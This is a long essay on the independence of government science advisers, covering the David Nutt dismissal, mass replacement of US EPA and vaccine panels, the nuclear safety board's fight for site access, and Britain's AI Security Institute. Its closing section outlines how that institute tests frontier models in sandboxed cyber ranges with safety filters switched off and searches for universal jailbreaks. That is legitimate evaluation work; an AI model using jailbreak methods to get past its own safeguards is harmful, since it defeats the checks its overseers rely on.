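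Nutt replied that he had reported evidence in his own field, and that his duties required him to do so. Under the code of practice, advisers were to act in the public interest and "with a presumption of openness". Richard Garside, the charity's director, wrote in an *Open letter to the Home Secretary* that Nutt had lectured as a professor at Imperial College London and had never given the impression that he was speaking for the council.

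The text of the lecture does not really support Garside's claim. Nutt repeatedly said "we" when he meant the council, and described its reports as an insider. He also argued that a drug's class should depend only on how much harm it does, which is a view about policy and goes beyond reporting evidence. Johnson's description of the lecture was therefore partly right.

The case for dismissing him is weaker. Johnson wanted advice about "matters of evidence", but under the 1971 Act the council advises on policy too. Its advice on both drugs was already public, so Nutt had not disclosed confidential advice. Phil Willis, who chaired the Commons science committee, demanded proof that Nutt had breached any part of the code of practice, as Dunt reported in *Johnson called in for questioning on Nutt sacking*. Johnson's main reason was that he had lost confidence in his adviser, which a minister can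 say of anyone who disagrees with him in public. He could have responded to the lecture with a speech instead of dismissing Nutt.

### The resignations

Les King, a chemist, and Marion Walker, a pharmacist, resigned from the council within days. Johnson met the remaining members on 10 November. He promised to wait for their advice before deciding how to classify a drug, and to explain in writing if he rejected it, but he refused to reinstate Nutt. Three more members then resigned: Simon Campbell, a chemist, John Marsden, a psychologist, and Ian Ragan, a consultant who had worked in the drug industry. Campbell told Chemistry World that, as far as he knew, the council had hardly any chemistry expertise left (*Chemist Simon Campbell one of latest to resign from UK drugs council*).

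The departures delayed the council's work. A group studying people who take several drugs at once suspended its outside work because it had no chair, and the technical committee had to take over King's work on new drugs. In January 2010 Johnson appointed Les Iversen, an Oxford pharmacologist who was already on the council, as interim chairman.

### The 2010 principles

In December 2009, the government published draft principles asking ministers and advisers to "work together to reach a shared position" and not to undermine "mutual trust". The ACMD objected that independent advisers must reach their conclusions without considering whether ministers will like them, and that nobody can measure trust objectively. The final version dropped the call for a shared position but kept the reference to mutual trust, as Corbyn (2010) reported in *Don't undermine mutual trust, scientific advisers told*.

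The UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010) allows advisers to publish their research, talk to the media and make their advice public even when it seems to contradict government policy, subject to normal confidentiality. Ministers should respect advisers' academic freedom. They should not prejudge advice or criticise it before publication, which was one of the council's main demands. A minister inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet its chair first, and the government should explain its reasons in public. In return, advisers should accept that ministers may weigh factors other than science, and should make clear in what capacity they are speaking.

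Nutt could have cited several of these rules in his defence. Johnson could have answered that the lecture undermined mutual trust, a phrase the principles do not define. Polly Taylor, the council's veterinary surgeon, resigned over that clause in the week the final version appeared. She wrote in her resignation letter that she had understood her duty was to follow the code of practice, not to keep a minister's favour. Other scientists were less worried, and Times Higher Education's *'Mutual trust' a matter of principle for scientists* (2010) reported that the groups representing them were divided.

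The principles also contain no rules on how ministers should appoint advisers or when they may dismiss them. They leave unclear how much less freedom a chair has than an ordinary member, although the council had accepted that some difference was reasonable and asked the government to define it. An adviser with a complaint takes it to the department's chief scientific adviser, and then to the government's. Both are officials, and neither can order a minister to reinstate anyone. To give the principles more weight, the Commons science committee had asked for them to become part of the Ministerial Code, the rules of conduct for ministers (UK Parliament's *Report on independent scientific advice to government*, 2009). Under later editions of the code, ministers should have regard to the principles.

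### The council's membership and Nutt's own committee

The resignations had left new drug bans open to possible legal challenge. The original 1971 rules required the council to have at least one member from each of six fields: medicine, dentistry, veterinary medicine, pharmacy, the pharmaceutical industry and other chemistry. By March 2010, members in four of these positions had resigned. Taylor, the vet, resigned within days of the council's advice to ban mephedrone, a stimulant then on legal sale. If ministers had to consult a council that by law included a vet, someone prosecuted under a new ban could try to argue that the council was not properly constituted.

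Parliament removed the list in the Police Reform and Social Responsibility Act 2011, along with the requirement to include people with experience of the social problems that drugs cause. Since November 2011, the Home Secretary has only had to appoint at least 20 people after consulting whichever organisations seem appropriate. There was a reasonable case for removing the list, because it left out psychology and epidemiology, which matter more to most decisions about drugs than dentistry does, and because one vacancy could cast doubt on an urgent ban. But the Act would now allow a council with no scientists, and scientists who resign in protest can no longer leave it without members the law requires.

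After his dismissal, Nutt founded the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, which reviews evidence for the public (Indymedia, *Prof David Nutt Lecture at University of Derby*, 2012). It was later renamed DrugScience. Ministers do not appoint its members and cannot dismiss them, so Nutt could write as its chair that the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 was "arguably the worst piece of legislation in living memory" (*Psychoactive Substances Bill*, 2016). But ministers have no duty to consult the committee, and they passed the law anyway.

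### Later disputes

Ministers have continued to overrule the council. In 2023 the council advised against controlling nitrous oxide (laughing gas) under the 1971 Act, but the government made the gas a class C drug. The principles allow this, because they require ministers to give advisers a fair hearing and an explanation, but not to follow their advice.

Under the principles, advisers should be free from interference, so interfering in the council's work would be a breach. Alex Stevens, a professor of criminal justice, resigned from the council in 2019 over what he saw as ministerial interference, according to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Professor David Nutt*. King and Walker had used the same remedy ten years earlier, before the principles existed, though one resignation does not prove that the principles have failed.

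The government has not revised the principles since 2010. The Government Office for Science's *Code of practice for scientific advisory committees and councils* (2021) contains more detailed rules, covers how departments should support their committees, and is due for an update every five years. Neither document has the legal force of the 1971 Act, which still obliges ministers to consult the council and lets them choose its chair.

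### Outside advisers and civil servants

Harris accused Johnson of confusing Nutt's "unpaid, part-time" role with that of a full-time adviser in the civil service. Johnson denied it, but the difference greatly affects what an adviser may say. The Civil Service Code requires civil servants to serve the government of the day whatever its politics, to carry out ministers' decisions, and not to disclose official information without permission. A Home Office scientist who gave Nutt's lecture without approval could have expected disciplinary action. The 2010 principles would not have helped, because they exclude civil servants and other employed advisers, including each department's chief scientific adviser. AISI's staff, who test frontier models, are also civil servants.

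Unlike a civil servant, Nutt could not challenge his dismissal as unfair at an employment tribunal, because he was not a government employee. But he also had less to lose. The post he lost was unpaid and he kept his professorship, whereas a civil servant who speaks out risks their salary.

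## US environmental and vaccine panels: conflict-of-interest rules and mass replacement

Alan Johnson dismissed a single adviser, but in the United States officials of both parties have dismissed whole committees at once, often saying that the members had conflicts of interest. In 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) barred scientists who held its research grants from serving on its advisory committees. It dismissed every member of its two main science panels in 2021 and again in 2025. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines. Conflicts of interest are a problem on such committees, but agencies had milder ways of dealing with them.

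### How agencies manage conflicts

Most outside experts on federal health committees are "special government employees", temporary staff who keep their ordinary jobs. Agencies look for conflicts of interest mainly by having each expert list their assets, income, debts and outside positions on a confidential form before their first meeting. Officials then compare the list with the committee's work.

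The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Ethics Program for Special Government Employees on Federal Advisory Committees* (2009) describes gaps in the system at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Members had to disclose the names of the shares they owned but not their value, and they did not have to list grants paid to their employers. The CDC asked for a full CV to help fill these gaps but did not require one.

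When officials find a conflict, they usually recuse the member, who stays on the committee but takes no part in work that would directly and predictably affect their finances. Under the rules in force in 2009, holding more than $15,000 of a company's shares barred a member from work affecting that company. Holding more than $25,000 in one company, or $50,000 across an industry, barred them from work affecting the whole industry. Members could sell the shares instead. Consulting and speaking fees came under a vaguer test of whether a reasonable person would question the member's impartiality.

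An agency can also grant a waiver if it judges that the government's need for a person's expertise outweighs their conflict of interest. Most of the CDC's waivers were limited, so the member could join in general discussion but not in specified decisions. The strictest option is not to appoint the person at all, but the agency then loses their knowledge even on subjects where they have no conflict.

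These rules depend on officials doing the paperwork properly, and in 2007 the CDC often did not. The inspector general examined the files of 246 members of 17 committees and found that the CDC had approved forms with at least one omission for 97 per cent of the members. Some omissions could be trivial, such as listing a paid job as an outside position but not also as a source of income. More worryingly, 64 per cent had potential conflicts that the CDC had missed or left unresolved, and 3 per cent had voted on matters that their waivers excluded. The CDC accepted all seven of the inspector general's recommendations.

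### The EPA's 2017 directive

On 31 October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, announced that nobody receiving an EPA grant could serve on the agency's advisory committees. Members with grants had to give up either the grant or the seat. Pruitt said that members of three committees had received $77 million in EPA grants over three years, and that advisers should be independent of the agency they advise.

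The concern about grants has some merit. An agency that pays for a scientist's research can stop paying, and a scientist who studies a pollutant may gain from rules that make the pollutant seem more important. But the EPA awarded research grants through competitions judged by other experts, and a grant did not normally depend on what its holder said about a regulation. The directive was also lopsided, and in practice it mainly affected university researchers. It exempted state, tribal and local governments that received EPA grants, and it placed no new limits on people paid by the companies the EPA regulates.

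The Government Accountability Office reported in 2019 that the academic share of the EPA's Science Advisory Board had fallen by 27 percentage points after January 2017. State officials and people from industry took many of the seats. The board's new chairman, Michael Honeycutt, worked for the Texas environmental regulator, and the new chairman of the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, Tony Cox, was a consultant whose clients had included the oil industry's trade association. The directive caused only part of this change, since Pruitt had also declined to renew members whose terms were ending. The auditors also found that the EPA had not consistently checked its advisers' financial disclosures, even though it had just tightened its conflict-of-interest rules.

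Three courts ruled against the EPA in 2020. A federal judge in New York struck down the ban on grant-holders because the agency had not explained why it was abandoning its long practice of letting them serve. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler*, the appeals court in Boston revived a dismissed lawsuit, holding that judges could enforce the Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirement of fair balance. The appeals court in Washington then found the directive unlawful, again because the agency had not justified its change of position. The EPA decided not to appeal the New York ruling.

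These rulings left open whether an agency could lawfully exclude its grant-holders, so a future administrator could try again with a better explanation. They also came too late to undo the appointments. Some scientists had already started working outside the official system. After the EPA disbanded a panel of specialists on particle pollution in 2018, they regrouped as the Independent Particulate Matter Review Panel and made their deliberations public (Finucane, 2025, *Federal Science Advisory Committees Are Being Defunded and Dismantled*). Like the committee David Nutt founded, the new panel could speak freely, but the government had no duty to consult it.

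### Replacement under both parties

In March 2021 President Biden's EPA administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed every member of the Science Advisory Board and the clean air committee, more than 40 people. He said the agency needed to restore its scientific integrity and invited the former members to reapply. Stanley Young, a statistician who lost his seat, sued, arguing that the new panels lacked proper industry representation. A federal judge ruled for the agency in 2022. In January 2025, about a week after Trump returned to office, the EPA dismissed both panels again.

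Regan had a better case than most officials who dismiss a whole committee, since courts had found that an unlawful rule helped shape the membership. But he could have waited for terms to expire, or appointed academics as seats opened. By removing everyone, he made it easier for the next administration to do the same. Experts who join either panel now have good reason to expect to leave when a new administration takes over, which makes the job look more like a political appointment.

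### The case for removing the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has advised the CDC since 1964 on who should receive which vaccines. The CDC's director can accept or reject its advice, but the advice has unusual legal weight because private insurers and Medicaid must cover the vaccines it recommends, and a federal programme uses its list to buy vaccines for children. The government's lawyers write that the committee's recommendations "anchor the national immunization system" (Woodward and Zorn, 2026, *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*).

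Kennedy, a longtime vaccine critic, gave his reasons for removing the members in a newspaper article that HHS, the health department, republished. He cited a 2000 congressional investigation, which found that four of the eight members who voted in 1997 on guidelines for Rotashield, a rotavirus vaccine, had financial ties to companies developing rival vaccines. The manufacturer later withdrew Rotashield because of severe side effects. Kennedy also wrote that most current members had received substantial funding from drug companies, that 97 per cent of members had omitted information from their disclosure forms, and that the committee had never recommended against a vaccine.

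In his broader argument, he said most members probably meant well, and he blamed "their immersion in a system of industry-aligned incentives and paradigms" rather than personal corruption. This is close to what Kwak calls cultural capture. There was also a political reason for replacing the members. According to HHS (2025), the Biden administration had appointed 13 of the 17 in 2024, which would have kept Trump's officials from choosing a majority until 2028.

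### What the disclosure records showed

The Rotashield finding was serious, but it was 25 years old. The 97 per cent figure came from the inspector general's audit of all 17 CDC committees, but Kennedy applied it to ACIP alone. He also wrongly claimed that ACIP had never recommended against a vaccine. In 2016 it voted against using the nasal-spray flu vaccine in the coming season. The department's announcement did not identify a conflict for any of the people it removed, as CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements* pointed out.

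The CDC had put members' disclosures online three months earlier. Only one of the 17 had reported a potential conflict, according to Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted*, a commentary that strongly opposed the removals. That member, a children's infectious disease specialist, had run vaccine trials and recused herself from decisions related to them. Over 25 years, 30 members had made 212 disclosures. More than a third concerned research money that manufacturers had paid to a member's institution, and only four members had reported owning shares.

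Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025), in the JAMA study *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, calculated the share of voting members at each meeting who had reported a financial conflict. The annual average fell from 42.8 per cent in 2000 to 5 per cent in 2024. Most of the remaining conflicts involved research funding. From 2016 on, fewer than 1 per cent of members at a typical meeting reported consulting fees, shares or royalties.

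These figures may be too high, because members sometimes reported past ties or ties that the CDC did not count as conflicts. They may also be too low, because they rely on members' own reports, which the 2009 audit had found unreliable. Even so, careless form-filling alone would not easily explain a fall this large, and the fall fits poorly with Kennedy's claim that the old conflicts persisted.

The records cannot settle his argument about outlook. People who spend their careers on vaccines probably tend to think well of them, and a disclosure form would not show that. That would be a reason to add some statisticians and drug safety specialists with no stake in the field, but it is a weak reason to remove everyone who knew the subject.

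### The new members

Kennedy named eight replacements two days later. They included Robert Malone, a biochemist who had worked on early mRNA technology and become a prominent critic of the Covid-19 vaccines, and Retsef Levi, a professor of operations management. Appointments had previously taken about two years and involved outreach to professional bodies, letters of recommendation and a steering committee review, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026).

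Kennedy had promised that the new members would not work directly for the vaccine industry. But Think Global Health reports that some had been paid witnesses in lawsuits against vaccine manufacturers. A person paid to testify that vaccines are dangerous also has a financial tie. In *Radical Transparency or Spin?*, Dinerstein, a doctor at the advocacy group American Council on Science and Health, called on Kennedy to fully disclose the new members' conflicts.

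In 2025 the new committee voted against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal and replaced the routine recommendation of Covid-19 vaccines with individual decisions by patients and their doctors. It also voted 8 to 3 to end the routine recommendation of a hepatitis B dose at birth for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus. In January 2026 the CDC's acting director cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11 without consulting the committee.

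### The lawsuit

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued in July 2025 over an earlier Covid-19 decision, and later added the new appointments to their case. On 16 March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy in Massachusetts ruled that they were likely to win on the main points. He suspended 13 of the committee's 15 appointments, the three votes and the January cuts. His order was preliminary and did not reinstate the 17 former members.

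Murphy reviewed each member and found that, even on a generous reading, only six of the 15 seemed to have meaningful experience with vaccines. That count assumed the two newest members were qualified. Six others, including a psychiatrist and a transplant surgeon, appeared to have none, and he judged the experience of the remaining three inadequate. Levi, one of those three, had published only two papers on vaccines, both in the months around his appointment. Murphy accepted that many members were experts in their own fields, but held that a vaccine committee needs vaccine expertise. He also faulted Kennedy for skipping the usual selection process without giving a reason.

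The government appealed only the suspension of the 13 appointments. Woodward and Zorn argue that an appointment has no legal effect by itself, because nothing changes until the CDC's director accepts a recommendation. They say the doctors should challenge the resulting policy, and judges should not check advisers' credentials. They also object that Murphy suspended more people than he needed to, including some he had not found unqualified, which left the committee too small to vote.

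The last objection is strong. When the appeals court in Boston heard the case on 6 October 2026, Chief Judge David Barron said Murphy had not explained in his order why the law allowed him to block the appointees. The committee had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). Without a working committee, new vaccines cannot join the recommended schedule. The medical groups replied that the order protected public health, and it did restore the June 2024 schedule. Still, a court that blocks a badly chosen committee cannot easily replace it with a good one.

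### The National Science Board

Even if Congress had fixed the vaccine committee's terms in law, that might not have protected its members much. The National Science Board oversees the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research. Congress created the board in 1950, and its members serve staggered six-year terms. On 24 April 2026, all of them received an email saying their positions were "terminated, effective immediately". The Associated Press report *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) put the number of members dismissed at 22, while AIP's *The Week of April 27, 2026* (2026) put it at 24.

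The board advised the government and also approved large grants. It was finishing a report on the state of American science and had a meeting scheduled for 5 May. The White House said that the board's powers might need updating and that the foundation's work was continuing. Concern about the board's powers may be a reason to ask Congress to change the law, but it doesn't explain why every member had to be removed at once.

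A term set by statute fixes the date an appointment ends if the member is not removed sooner. It protects the member from removal only if the law also limits the president's power to remove them, and the board's statute does not. Staggered terms are meant to stop one administration from choosing every member, but they cannot do this if a president can empty every seat on the same day. The Biden administration had weakened the principle to a lesser degree by filling 13 of the vaccine committee's 17 seats in one year.

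Replacing a committee's members can also be more useful to an official than abolishing it. Nixon gained no new source of advice when he closed PSAC, whereas Kennedy's appointees inherited the old committee's name and its influence over what insurers must cover. Patients and doctors who trusted the committee's recommendations might not notice that different people were now making them.

### Strict rules and loose rules

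If the EPA and CDC had strictly excluded people with conflicts of interest, they would have lost some of their best advisers. The people who know most about vaccine trials have usually run some, often with a manufacturer's money, and many of the scientists who study air pollution rely on EPA grants. American Action Forum's *Federal Advisory Committees* says that agencies in general must weigh tighter conflict rules against the loss of specialised knowledge. Loose rules have drawbacks too. The CDC gave waivers to every member of its vaccine committee in the 1990s, according to Kennedy's article, and in 2007 it was still approving forms without resolving the conflicts they revealed.

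Recusal prevents conflicted votes without losing the member's expertise, provided that someone checks the disclosure forms. In February 2024, one member of the vaccine committee sat out a vote on a diphtheria and tetanus vaccine because he was working with its nonprofit manufacturer on an unrelated treatment for diarrhoea. The committee could still draw on his knowledge for the rest of the meeting.

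Recusal works here because the committee considers many products from many manufacturers. Frontier AI has only a few leading developers, and an adviser with shares in one of them has a stake in what the government says about its rivals, so recusal could keep that person out of most of the work. This makes it more tempting to exclude people with conflicts altogether, as when Collin Burns was removed from CAISI over ties to an AI company. Rules that stop AI auditors from owning shares in the firms they audit are another example of exclusion.

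A conflict-of-interest rule also has to cover ties to every side of a dispute. Pruitt's directive covered money from the EPA but not from the companies the agency regulates. Kennedy ruled out people who worked for vaccine makers but not people who had been paid to testify against them.

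## The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board: access to the sites it oversees

The EPA's science panels and the vaccine committee depended on the officials they advised for their appointments and much of their information. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which reviews safety at American nuclear weapons sites, has much stronger formal rights. The Energy Secretary must give it the information it considers necessary and respond publicly to its recommendations. In 2018 the Energy Department tried to narrow that access, and the board spent almost four years regaining it. In 2026, when the board had only one member left, the department began refusing access again.

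### A board that can advise but not command

During the Cold War, the government kept outside overseers away from its weapons plants to produce as many weapons as possible. Workers, neighbours and the environment suffered serious harm, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026). After revelations of reckless operations at the plants, Congress created the board in 1988 as an independent agency within the executive branch. The president nominates its five members, who must be civilians, and the Senate confirms them.

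The Energy Secretary both runs the weapons sites and regulates their nuclear safety, so without the board the Energy Department would largely be checking itself. In 2020, the board had about 100 staff and cost roughly $30 million a year (Leone, 2020, *After Turf Wars, DNFSB, DOE Working on Info-Sharing Accord*). Congress funds the board through an appropriation separate from the department's budget.

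Some staff are resident inspectors stationed at the sites, much as METR's reviewers now work inside AI companies. The board keeps them working even when government funding lapses. Other staff read safety documents, sit in on the department's meetings and visit the sites to review particular hazards. The board can also hold hearings and issue subpoenas.

The board's main tool is the formal recommendation. Under the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations*, it must send the Secretary a draft at least 30 days before the final version. It then publishes the recommendation, and the Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it, though the board can allow up to 45 more. If the Secretary rejects any part, the board can reaffirm its advice. The Secretary must then publish a final decision with reasons, but can still reject the advice.

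Even when the department accepts a recommendation, it may not carry it out. In 2020 the board recommended changes to the department's own nuclear safety requirements. It reaffirmed the recommendation on 1 June 2021, and the Secretary issued a final decision on 8 September, according to a workshop presentation by Oberreuter (2022), *Recommendation 2020-1, Nuclear Safety Requirements, Reaffirmation*. In 2026 the department had still not delivered some of the work it had promised the board in its implementation plan.

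The board can also write to the Secretary and require a report by a set date. It used this power after the department rejected its advice on the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which handles tritium for nuclear weapons. In 2023 it required the department to report every year on how it was protecting nearby workers from a serious accident, such as a fire after an earthquake.

### What Order 140.1 restricted

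For 17 years, the department dealt with the board under a manual written with the board's input. The manual covered workers on the sites and every defence nuclear facility. In May 2018 the department replaced it with Order 140.1, which narrowed the board's access in several ways.

The order defined "public health and safety" as the safety of people outside a site's boundary, which put hazards that could kill only the site's own workers outside the board's oversight. It also exempted facilities in the lower hazard categories, and any others that the department judged unable to harm the public. Officials could withhold drafts and other internal deliberations, and could keep the board's staff out of meetings where officials had not yet reached a decision.

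The law at the time entitled the board to "ready access" to whatever "the Board considers necessary". The order left out the second phrase, which implied that the department would decide what the board needed. The board's staff found that the order could limit oversight to 29 per cent of the department's defence nuclear facilities (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2018). The board would have had no role at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground store for radioactive waste in New Mexico.

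Refusals soon followed. At a hearing in August 2018, staff testified that since May they had had trouble getting information, including on a worker's complaint at Los Alamos, and documents about safety problems at the laboratory's plutonium facility (Insurance Journal, 2018). In April 2019 Joyce Connery, a board member, said that officials at one site had shut staff out of certain meetings "two times in a row", which she called a "140 roadblock" (Leone, 2019, *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order*).

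Department officials said at the August hearing that they were not changing their approach to safety. Part of their position is easy to defend, because the board has no authority to run the sites and officials may speak less frankly if outsiders are listening, which was Judge Wilkey's argument for secrecy in *Soucie v. David*. But advice on a new building or rule is most useful while officials can still easily change the plans. The board pointed out that Congress had asked for the board's views early in the design of new facilities, before the department made its decisions.

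### How the board recovered its access

The board made the dispute public. After the first hearing, it wrote to Energy Secretary Rick Perry that the order "wrongly attempts to diminish" its ability to do its job, and offered to help revise the order if he suspended it (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2018). The board's four members, who included Republicans and Democrats, were unanimous. They also wrote to the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses of Congress. A second hearing, in November, examined how the order might affect resident inspectors, and the board planned a third in New Mexico.

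The Energy Communities Alliance, which represents local governments near the sites, asked the department to pause the order until those governments and the public could comment (*ECA publishes letter to DOE regarding new policy on DNFSB*, 2018). In 2019 Bruce Hamilton, the board's chairman, told a House subcommittee that he hoped the department would "fix" the order during its review.

Without waiting for the department, Congress replaced "ready access" with "prompt and unfettered access" in the defence act for fiscal year 2020, the same law that required the Pentagon to keep using JASON. Under the act, the Secretary may refuse access to a person from the board only if that person lacks the right security clearance or does not need the access for their work. The act explicitly included employees and contractors at the sites in the board's mission. It also barred the board from publishing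 the department's internal deliberations, a rule that makes sense only if the board is entitled to see them. Every six months, the board must now tell Congress which written requests the Secretary has denied, and the Secretary must explain why.

Congress's auditors backed the board's reading of the law. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) concluded that parts of the order had been inconsistent even with the older, weaker statute. The department revised the order, and Congress directed it and the board to put their working relationship in writing. David Turk, the deputy energy secretary, and Connery, by then the board's chair, signed a memorandum of understanding in February 2022. A supplementary agreement that June covered practical matters such as resident inspectors and access to databases. Either side can end that agreement with 90 days' notice.

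The legal right of access was probably the board's greatest advantage. Members of PSAC could complain only that a president was ignoring them, but the board could cite a statute, and auditors could compare the order with it. AISI has no legal right of access to the AI models it tests. The board's separate appropriation also mattered, because Perry could not end its funding the way the Pentagon's research office ended JASON's contract in 2019. Because the board could publish its letters and hold hearings, members of Congress learned of the order's effects directly from it and did not have to rely on the department's account.

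Even with these advantages, the board waited more than a year and a half for the new law and more than two years after that for the agreement.

### Slow, divided and costly?

The board was in poor shape when the dispute began. In 2017 its chairman, Sean Sullivan, had proposed to the White House that the government abolish it. Reviewers in 2018 found a dysfunctional culture at the agency. In *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), the GAO was still recommending better management, including a staffing plan that specified who was responsible for each goal, how they would achieve it and by when.

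These failings are real and make the members' unanimity over Order 140.1 more striking. They do not justify the order, since keeping inspectors out of meetings would not make a badly managed agency work better. The complaint about cost is weaker. The board cost less than the OTA would in today's money, and it oversees work in which one accident could kill people and close a plant. It is harder to say whether the board is slow. Its disputes with the department can last for years, but the board spends much of that time waiting for the department to reply or to do what it promised.

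### One member out of five

The 2020 defence act also stopped board members, in most cases, from staying on after their terms ended, which later hurt the board. The rule prevents a president from relying indefinitely on members whose terms have expired, but it also means that seats become vacant when terms end, even if nobody has been nominated to fill them.

By January 2025 only two members remained, one short of a quorum. Acting chairman Thomas Summers's term ended on 18 October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to require reports from the department. The Spokesman-Review reported in October that the board would be unable to issue formal recommendations from January 2026, after a year without a quorum. No new members arrived in time. The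 board can still give advice, but it can no longer issue recommendations that the Secretary must answer in public.

Unlike at the National Science Board, the Trump administration did not have to dismiss anyone to bring this about, and it is not solely to blame. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Chronicles Concerns Regarding Lack of Access* (2026), a statement from the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns for stricter oversight of the weapons sites, says that neither the Biden nor the Trump administration made a concerted effort to fill the board.

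### The refusals of 2026

In July 2025 the board told Congress that the Secretary of Energy had denied none of its requests in the previous six months. In January 2026 it again reported no formal denials, but complained of delays. Its next report, sent on 10 July 2026, listed eight explicit denials and called the board's access problems "the most significant in its history" (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026).

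Many of the refusals came from NNSA, the department's nuclear weapons agency. It ended the board's access to a regular call in which NNSA sites discussed safety problems, and stopped sending weekly reports from Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee. At the Nevada test site, it withdrew reports, schedules and access to databases, then restored some of the documents with passages blacked out. It also closed planning meetings on repairs and upgrades to the board's staff, who had attended them for a decade.

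Two senior officials, James McConnell and Gregory Sosson, set out the department's reasons in a memorandum to site managers on 10 March 2026. They wrote that the board advises and does not regulate, that some of its staff had reportedly sought access beyond what the law allows, and that the department had to protect the president's and the Secretary's right to deliberate in private. They told managers not to share draft safety rules, and not to answer any request that might fall outside the board's authority until headquarters had reviewed it.

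The board rebutted the memorandum in a letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright on 29 April. The officials had cited a clause that excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the board's functions but left out the next sentence, which entitles the board to any information on those weapons that it needs for its work. Their ban on sharing drafts repeated a position that Congress had rejected in the 2020 act. It also contradicted the department's revised order, which was still in force.

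The department is right that the board's authority has limits. Some buildings at the weapons sites have nothing to do with nuclear weapons, and an overseer that decides for itself what it needs to see could ask for too much. But Congress knew this when it left the final decision to the board rather than to the Secretary or a court.

The dispute has already stopped safety work. The board was reviewing the electrical testers that workers use at the Pantex plant in Texas, where they assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. A stray current in a nuclear explosive could be very dangerous. NNSA supported two meetings on the subject early in 2026. On 11 March, the day after the memorandum's date, it paused its help while it considered whether the review was within the board's authority. It had not answered by July.

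The department was also rewriting its safety rules and withholding the drafts from the board. The board had asked for proposed changes to the rules on workers' exposure to radiation, and for a memorandum on dropping the principle that doses should be as low as reasonably achievable, but received neither. In August the department announced that it had revised 46 operating directives and cancelled four others under an initiative called Project Velocity. In November lawmakers asked the department's acting inspector general to examine whether the changes had weakened safety and how much contractors had influenced them, in a letter that does not mention the board (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

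The 2020 act gives the board little help when the Secretary does not reply. It requires the board to report denials, and an official who leaves a request unanswered has not issued one. Wright had not answered the April letter by July, when Lee listed long-overdue requests as "constructive" denials. That list has an effect only if Congress acts on it. The board could try a subpoena, but its only member would be opposing a cabinet secretary who serves the same president.

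The board can still publish safety concerns, but only about what it manages to learn. In the summer of 2026 it warned Congress about a fire at Los Alamos in a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium. It was the fourth preventable fire of this kind since 2023, according to *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026). *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported on 23 November that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site. The information it could not get included schedules of highly hazardous work.

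## Britain's AI Security Institute: testing by consent of the developers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release because their developers agree to it. Unlike the nuclear safety board, which could cite a statute when officials refused it documents, AISI has no law entitling it to access. In September 2026, news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The White House reportedly dropped the request within weeks, but a foreign government had interrupted AISI's work without having to change any law.

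### A directorate of government

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, the month he hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on its *Fourth progress report*. Its website describes it as a research organisation and a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The state employs its staff and funds its work, so ministers can threaten its budget but developers cannot. Ministers could also close AISI without Parliament repealing any law, because it has no statute of its own. Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

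AISI has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It had just over 30 researchers in the spring of 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has brought top technical talent into government despite paying less than private companies. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser when AISI published its first report on trends in frontier AI, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Her two roles gave AISI the kind of direct route to the head of government that PSAC gained only after Sputnik.

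### How a test works

At the Bletchley Park summit, developers agreed to let AISI test their models before release. The agreement was voluntary, so each developer decides which models to submit, how early and on what terms. In 2024 a Commons committee was worried by reports that AISI could not get some models before release, according to Computer Weekly. Access had improved by July 2026, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI was receiving recent "core" frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports. AISI also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and it advertises "priority access to top models" to recruits.

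The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) explains how staff test whether a model could carry out a cyberattack. They build a cyber range, a network that mimics a real one. They connect the model to tools so that it can act as an agent, taking many steps without human help, and give it a task such as finding a protected piece of data. The agent runs inside a sandbox, a virtual computer isolated from the institute's other systems. Staff repeat the task many times and compare models.

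Developers normally fit their models with filters that block dangerous requests. They let AISI switch some of these off because it is a "trusted testing partner". AISI can then measure what a model could do for an attacker who had found a way round those filters. It tests the safeguards separately by having staff look for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's safety rules.

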